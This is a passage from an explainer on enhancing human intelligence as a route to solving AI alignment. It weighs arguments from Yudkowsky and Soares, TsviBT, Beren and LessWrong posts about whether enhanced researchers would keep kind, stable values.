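Yudkowsky and Soares would rather enhance people than ask an AI to solve the alignment problem, because humans come "pre-aligned". Modestly enhanced researchers would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. They would need to be intelligent enough to design a safe superintelligence, but not superintelligent themselves. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a companion page, adds that people have some chance of telling who is really kind and who is somewhat sociopathic.

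The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement expects the remaining problems to be manageable under certain conditions:

- The people chosen are visibly altruistic from the start.
- Their intelligence increases only slowly.
- They work in a well-designed institution that gives them good incentives.
- Frontier AI development has already stopped, so that a large number of them can work on the problem for years or decades.

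The last condition matters because enhanced researchers would probably lose a race against companies building unsafe AI. Yudkowsky and Soares are also unsure whether the biology will work, and they recommend pursuing other options too.

Having a human brain is by itself a weak guarantee of good values, since dictators also have human brains. The plan therefore depends heavily on choosing the right people and on the enhancement preserving their kindness.

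### If anyone could be enhanced

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification and writes online as TsviBT, has assessed whether amplification would make an AI catastrophe more or less likely. He assumes the technology would be open to everyone, because he thinks restricting it to good people would be mostly unworkable and ethically problematic.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), TsviBT gives the case for human intelligence amplification (HIA) as a way to reduce existential risk (X-risk). He first applies the reversal test, noting that hardly anyone thinks making people less intelligent would make AI safer. He also thinks that doing good usually takes more understanding than doing harm. For example, anyone can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. He adds that if millions of brilliant people were already curing diseases,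 there would be less reason to gamble on AI.

He sees advantages even in making AI developers more intelligent, because they might find the danger harder to ignore. People recoil from a needle that has just been in someone with HIV, although they can't see the virus, because they understand what it does.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), his case against amplification, argues that it would speed up some activities much more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hard thinking takes up 90 per cent of the time needed to develop dangerous AI but only 20 per cent of the time needed to regulate it, because regulators spend most of their time persuading and negotiating. If everyone thinks ten times faster, development takes 19 per cent as long as before and regulation takes 82 per cent as long. Speeding everything up equally wouldn't help either. If dangerous AI is 20 years away and a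 solution to alignment is 40 years away, doubling the speed of both makes them 10 and 20 years away, and dangerous AI still comes first.

Alignment research may also depend more on patience, humility and wisdom, which IQ tests don't measure well. TsviBT compares raising IQ alone to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. One of his readers pointed out that millions of people have an IQ above 145 and almost none are trying to reduce the risk from AI. The reader concluded that intelligence does little for strategic judgment, but some of these people may think the risk is small.

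Amplification could also affect people's values by changing how others treat them. Adults might struggle to teach values to extraordinarily intelligent children, or to notice when the children were lying. The children might become selfish or nihilistic if other people persecuted them. And people who chose a controversial enhancement for themselves or their children might already be unusually reckless.

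Most of the arguments about speed assume that AI development is continuing, so a lasting halt would weaken them much more than it would weaken the warnings about values. Open access to enhancement would make it impossible to enhance only people who are visibly altruistic. A commenter on *New cause area*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested offering free cognitive enhancement only to people who also accept moral enhancement, but admitted that somebody would have to decide what counts as moral improvement.

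### Four methods and what they could do to motives

TsviBT, in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), aims for people seven standard deviations above average. If ability follows a bell curve, about one person in a billion is six standard deviations above average and one in a trillion is seven, so there is probably nobody alive at that level. These are four of the methods he considers:

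| Method | Possible gain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting or editing the genes of embryos | About 50 IQ points using existing genetic scores | Giving an engineered cell the right chemical state to develop into a healthy baby |
| Editing genes in an adult's brain | At most 2 or 3 standard deviations (30 to 45 IQ points) | Getting the editing molecules into enough cells without damaging their DNA |
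| Brain implants | Unknown | A large effect probably needs over a million connections, and current implants have fewer than 10,000 |
| Uploading (simulating a scanned brain on a computer) | Not limited by the size of the skull | Nobody knows much about the slower processes in neurons |

*Selecting or editing embryos* relies on a genetic score that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Existing scores explain a little over 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, so they correlate with IQ at about 0.35 (√0.12). TsviBT rounds this down to a third, so choosing a genome that scores ten standard deviations above average should raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. A score that explained half the variation would raise IQ by about 7.1 standard deviations, if the relationship stayed the same so far above average.

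The child would still have a human body and a human childhood, which is a good reason to expect mostly human motives. The genetic change would also be small in one sense. Suppose intelligence depends on 10,000 equally important variants, and a person has a 50% chance of getting the helpful version of each. The average person has 5,000 helpful versions, and someone seven standard deviations above average has 5,350. That is only 50 more than someone at six standard deviations, and a few people at six are probably alive today.

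This is less reassuring if the same genes affect other traits. Suppose the variants that raise intelligence also slightly raise callousness, with a genetic correlation of 0.1. A child seven standard deviations above average in intelligence would have an inherited tendency to callousness 0.7 standard deviations above average, higher than about 76 per cent of people. The correlation could just as easily be negative, which would make the child kinder. Parents could also select against callousness if researchers knew which variants to avoid.

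But this method would create a new person with no earlier values to keep, rather than amplify Ruth, and nobody can tell whether an embryo is altruistic. The approach TsviBT considers most promising therefore can't meet the supplement's first condition in the ordinary way. Researchers could enhance many children and later choose the kindest adults among them, but by then the others would be just as intelligent.

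*Editing an adult's genes* would act on Ruth herself. TsviBT expects smaller gains in intelligence because many genes are no longer active in adults and the edits would miss many cells. These limits might also protect her motives, but uneven editing could strengthen some parts of her brain relative to others.

*Implants* could connect distant parts of one brain, or connect two people's brains. These connections might let signals from one area overwhelm the rest, or let another person's impulses influence Ruth. Electrodes have overridden motives before. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a LessWrong post, describes a patient who could press a button to stimulate her own thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. She found it so pleasurable that she kept pressing the button and neglected all her obligations. With implants, doctors could at least add connections gradually and watch for changes,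 but current electrodes kill more neurons than they record.

*Uploading* carries by far the highest risk of value drift, according to TsviBT. The structures beneath the cortex are especially important to what people value, and they vary more than the cortex, so they would be harder to model accurately. Engineers would copy what they could and fill in the rest by trial and error. An upload could lose its affection for its children and still get a perfect score on a test of puzzle-solving. But uploads would also be the easiest people to check, because engineers could compare different versions and undo a change. For example, Ruth's family could ask an earlier version of her what she thought of the new one.

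None of these methods can yet produce the researchers the plan needs. Companies already screen embryos for disease risk, but strong amplification would require much more. Beren (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, notes that scientists have made eggs and sperm from other cells in mice but not in humans. He estimates that large-scale use is 15 to 30 years away, and that it would take 40 to 50 years in all for the children to grow up and solve the problem. In comments on his second post, TsviBT thought that $200 million to $1 billion could plausibly make strong genetic enhancement technically possible in five to ten years. Even then, the children would need about 20 years to grow up, so AI development would have to halt for at least 25 years.

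### Changing one part of a balanced brain

Yudkowsky himself strongly warned in 2009 that enhancing one part of the brain can upset the rest, because each part evolved to work with the others as they are. He pointed out that a slight imbalance in neurotransmitters may be enough to cause psychosis.

His main example was Williams syndrome, which results from a missing piece of chromosome 7. People with it struggle with arithmetic and shapes, but they talk fluently and are extremely sociable, and as children they lack the usual fear of strangers. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon suggested that because the rest of their brain is smaller than usual, their frontal cortex is disproportionately large and its social signals dominate. A reader proposed that they talk well because they practise the one thing they can do well, but Yudkowsky doubted that practice could explain the missing fear. If Deacon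 is right, changing the relative size of brain areas can change how much a person likes other people.

A commenter on TsviBT's overview described experiments on mice whose neural stem cells divided more often than usual. The mice grew bigger but disordered brains and were unusually antisocial and aggressive. The commenter therefore recommended staying within the range of gene activity already found in humans.

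TsviBT discusses a related principle called *Algernon's law*. If evolution could easily have made a change to the brain but didn't, the change probably brings no net benefit to reproduction. People trying to enhance intelligence today can sometimes get around this because they have resources that evolution lacked. A brain that burned more energy might have starved our ancestors but would hardly be a problem for someone with easy access to food. Their aims also differ from evolution's, so they might accept a change that made people more intelligent but less interested in having children, although that would itself be a change in values.

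Yudkowsky was mainly warning about people who want to become a hundred times as intelligent, whereas the supplement proposes going only a step or two beyond Einstein. This removes much of the apparent contradiction. But he also feared that a person's goals might shift so gradually that she wouldn't notice, and small steps make such a shift harder to detect.

### Drift from what evolution wanted

A more speculative argument is that drift in values stopped people from becoming more intelligent. *human intelligence may be alignment limited*, another LessWrong post, starts from the idea that children's minds improve themselves as they grow up. A longer childhood allows more improvement, but also more divergence from the goals evolution gave them.

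The post compares two explanations for the limit on human intelligence. One is that a highly intelligent brain needs very precise genes, which random mutations keep disrupting. The other is that, beyond some point, drift in values reduces evolutionary fitness more than the extra ability increases it. The post favours the second explanation because very intelligent people's minds differ so much that they don't seem to share one precise design. Some can't picture objects in three dimensions, and others can't remember faces.

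This is weak evidence. Different people carry different harmful mutations, so the first explanation also predicts varied minds. Other limits are possible, such as the size of head that fits through the birth canal. The post hypothesizes that drift might show up in safe, well-fed societies as fewer children and more obsessive hobbies.

Drifting from evolution's goals is also different from drifting from our own. Ruth cares more about Bach than about her genetic fitness, and she doesn't regret it. But anyone who created highly intelligent children to work on AI safety would be in evolution's position, because the children might understand exactly why they existed and decide to study music instead.

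### Whether people are easier to align than AI

Beren thinks enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI systems. People have selfish drives for power, pleasure and status, and power often corrupts them. Some are very good at deceiving others. Developers can read much of an AI's written reasoning, restore an earlier version of it, retrain it and copy a version they trust, but nobody can do any of this with a living person. A child may also recognise a moral lesson as propaganda and learn the opposite.

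Research on people would be slow too. Scientists would have to wait about 20 years to learn how each set of genes affected someone's character. They would also have hardly any data on people seven standard deviations above average in intelligence.

Beren and the supplement partly discuss different plans. Beren imagines factories producing up to ten million enhanced people a year, some with IQs in the 300s, who would soon run the economy. The supplement proposes a team of researchers. If 1 per cent of enhanced people would seriously abuse their power, a team of 20 would have about an 18 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99²⁰), while a population of 1,000 would almost certainly include some. Colleagues can restrain one bad member of a team, but only if that person can't do great harm alone.

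Beren's argument is mostly about how much control we have over a mind, whereas the supplement's is about how close that mind is to ours before we intervene. Control is of limited use to people who don't know what to correct. Enhancement could also change a person whose mind started out close to ours, and if nobody can reverse the change, that initial closeness is not much help.

Beren also argues that the morals people most want an AI to have are largely cultural and that people pass them on through language. If so, an enhanced child in a loving family could learn them like any other child. But an AI could also learn them from human writing, which would remove one of the main reasons for preferring enhanced people to AI.

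### Does introspection keep values stable?

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* is more hopeful, claiming that "value stability scales with introspection". The post proposes enhancing people with brain implants. It argues that people can guide changes in their own minds because they have some access to them. As they become more intelligent, they would understand more neuroscience and evolutionary psychology, notice harmful patterns earlier and correct them. For example, someone who knew that humans evolved to feel less empathy for outsiders could watch for this in herself.

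This would answer Yudkowsky's fear of gradual drift, but the post supports it with reasoning and examples, and cites no study in which better introspection kept people's values stable. The post concedes that ordinary people do badly when they suddenly gain power, and suggests that most of them don't try to keep their values consistent and have no good model of how reward works in their brains. That may be true, but it doesn't show that people who did try would succeed.

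Research on ordinary people also gives the claim little support. Many people in the Swedish park argued against their own moral opinions without noticing, and the Tibetan monastics said they had no self but still feared losing it. These studies don't refute the claim, because the people in them had neither the accurate self-knowledge nor the extra intelligence that the post describes, but they suggest that ordinary introspection is a poor safeguard.

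Introspection can also weaken a value. When Dai examined his boredom and sympathy, he became less sure that he had a reason to keep them. Someone who can see and adjust her own motives can keep or remove them, depending on what she thinks of them.

The post also uses "value stability" in an unusual sense, to mean roughly a person's tendency to take a decisive action that ends the danger from AI and then leaves humanity free to reflect, with as little interference in human culture as possible. Ruth could have this tendency and still stop loving music, while a selfish person would lack it even if their values never changed.

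Researchers could test a modest version of the claim by assessing people's values and conduct before and after years of training in introspection, and comparing any changes with those in people who had no training. The post suggests interviewing candidates' friends and relatives to find out who is kind. Repeating the interviews after the training could show whether those candidates stayed kind.

### Kindness without a promise

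Even stable kindness might not be enough to protect the people who already exist. One commenter on the post warned that someone who became vastly more intelligent and stayed kind, but had no specific commitment to those people, could easily end up with some form of utilitarianism. The commenter thought nearly every form of it would justify using the matter in our bodies for something better.

Suppose the resources that keep one person alive could support 1,000 new beings who are just as happy. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible should replace that person with them, and then do the same with everyone else. "Nearly every form" of utilitarianism is too strong, since some utilitarians give no weight to creating new happy beings. But the worry is still serious, because the enhanced person could reach this conclusion by making her kindness simpler and more general, which Ngo calls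 value systematization.

The post's author replied that killing people isn't particularly kind to most of them, so an entity that became powerful while remaining kind would probably not do it, whereas a mind that wanted only to maximise pleasure would. This fairly describes what people now mean by kindness, but the commenter had asked whether the enhanced person would still mean the same thing by it.

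The commenter would therefore look for honest people who have made great sacrifices to keep promises, without expecting a reward. A promise to look after existing people would at least be about specific people. But keeping it would depend on the enhanced person still thinking, like Ross and unlike a utilitarian, that promises matter for their own sake. So the plan may need researchers whose values remain complex enough to include both kindness and loyalty.

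The commenter compared such a promise to staying in love through many years of change, but added that a couple can grow together, while an enhanced researcher would have to go on caring about people who could no longer keep up with her.
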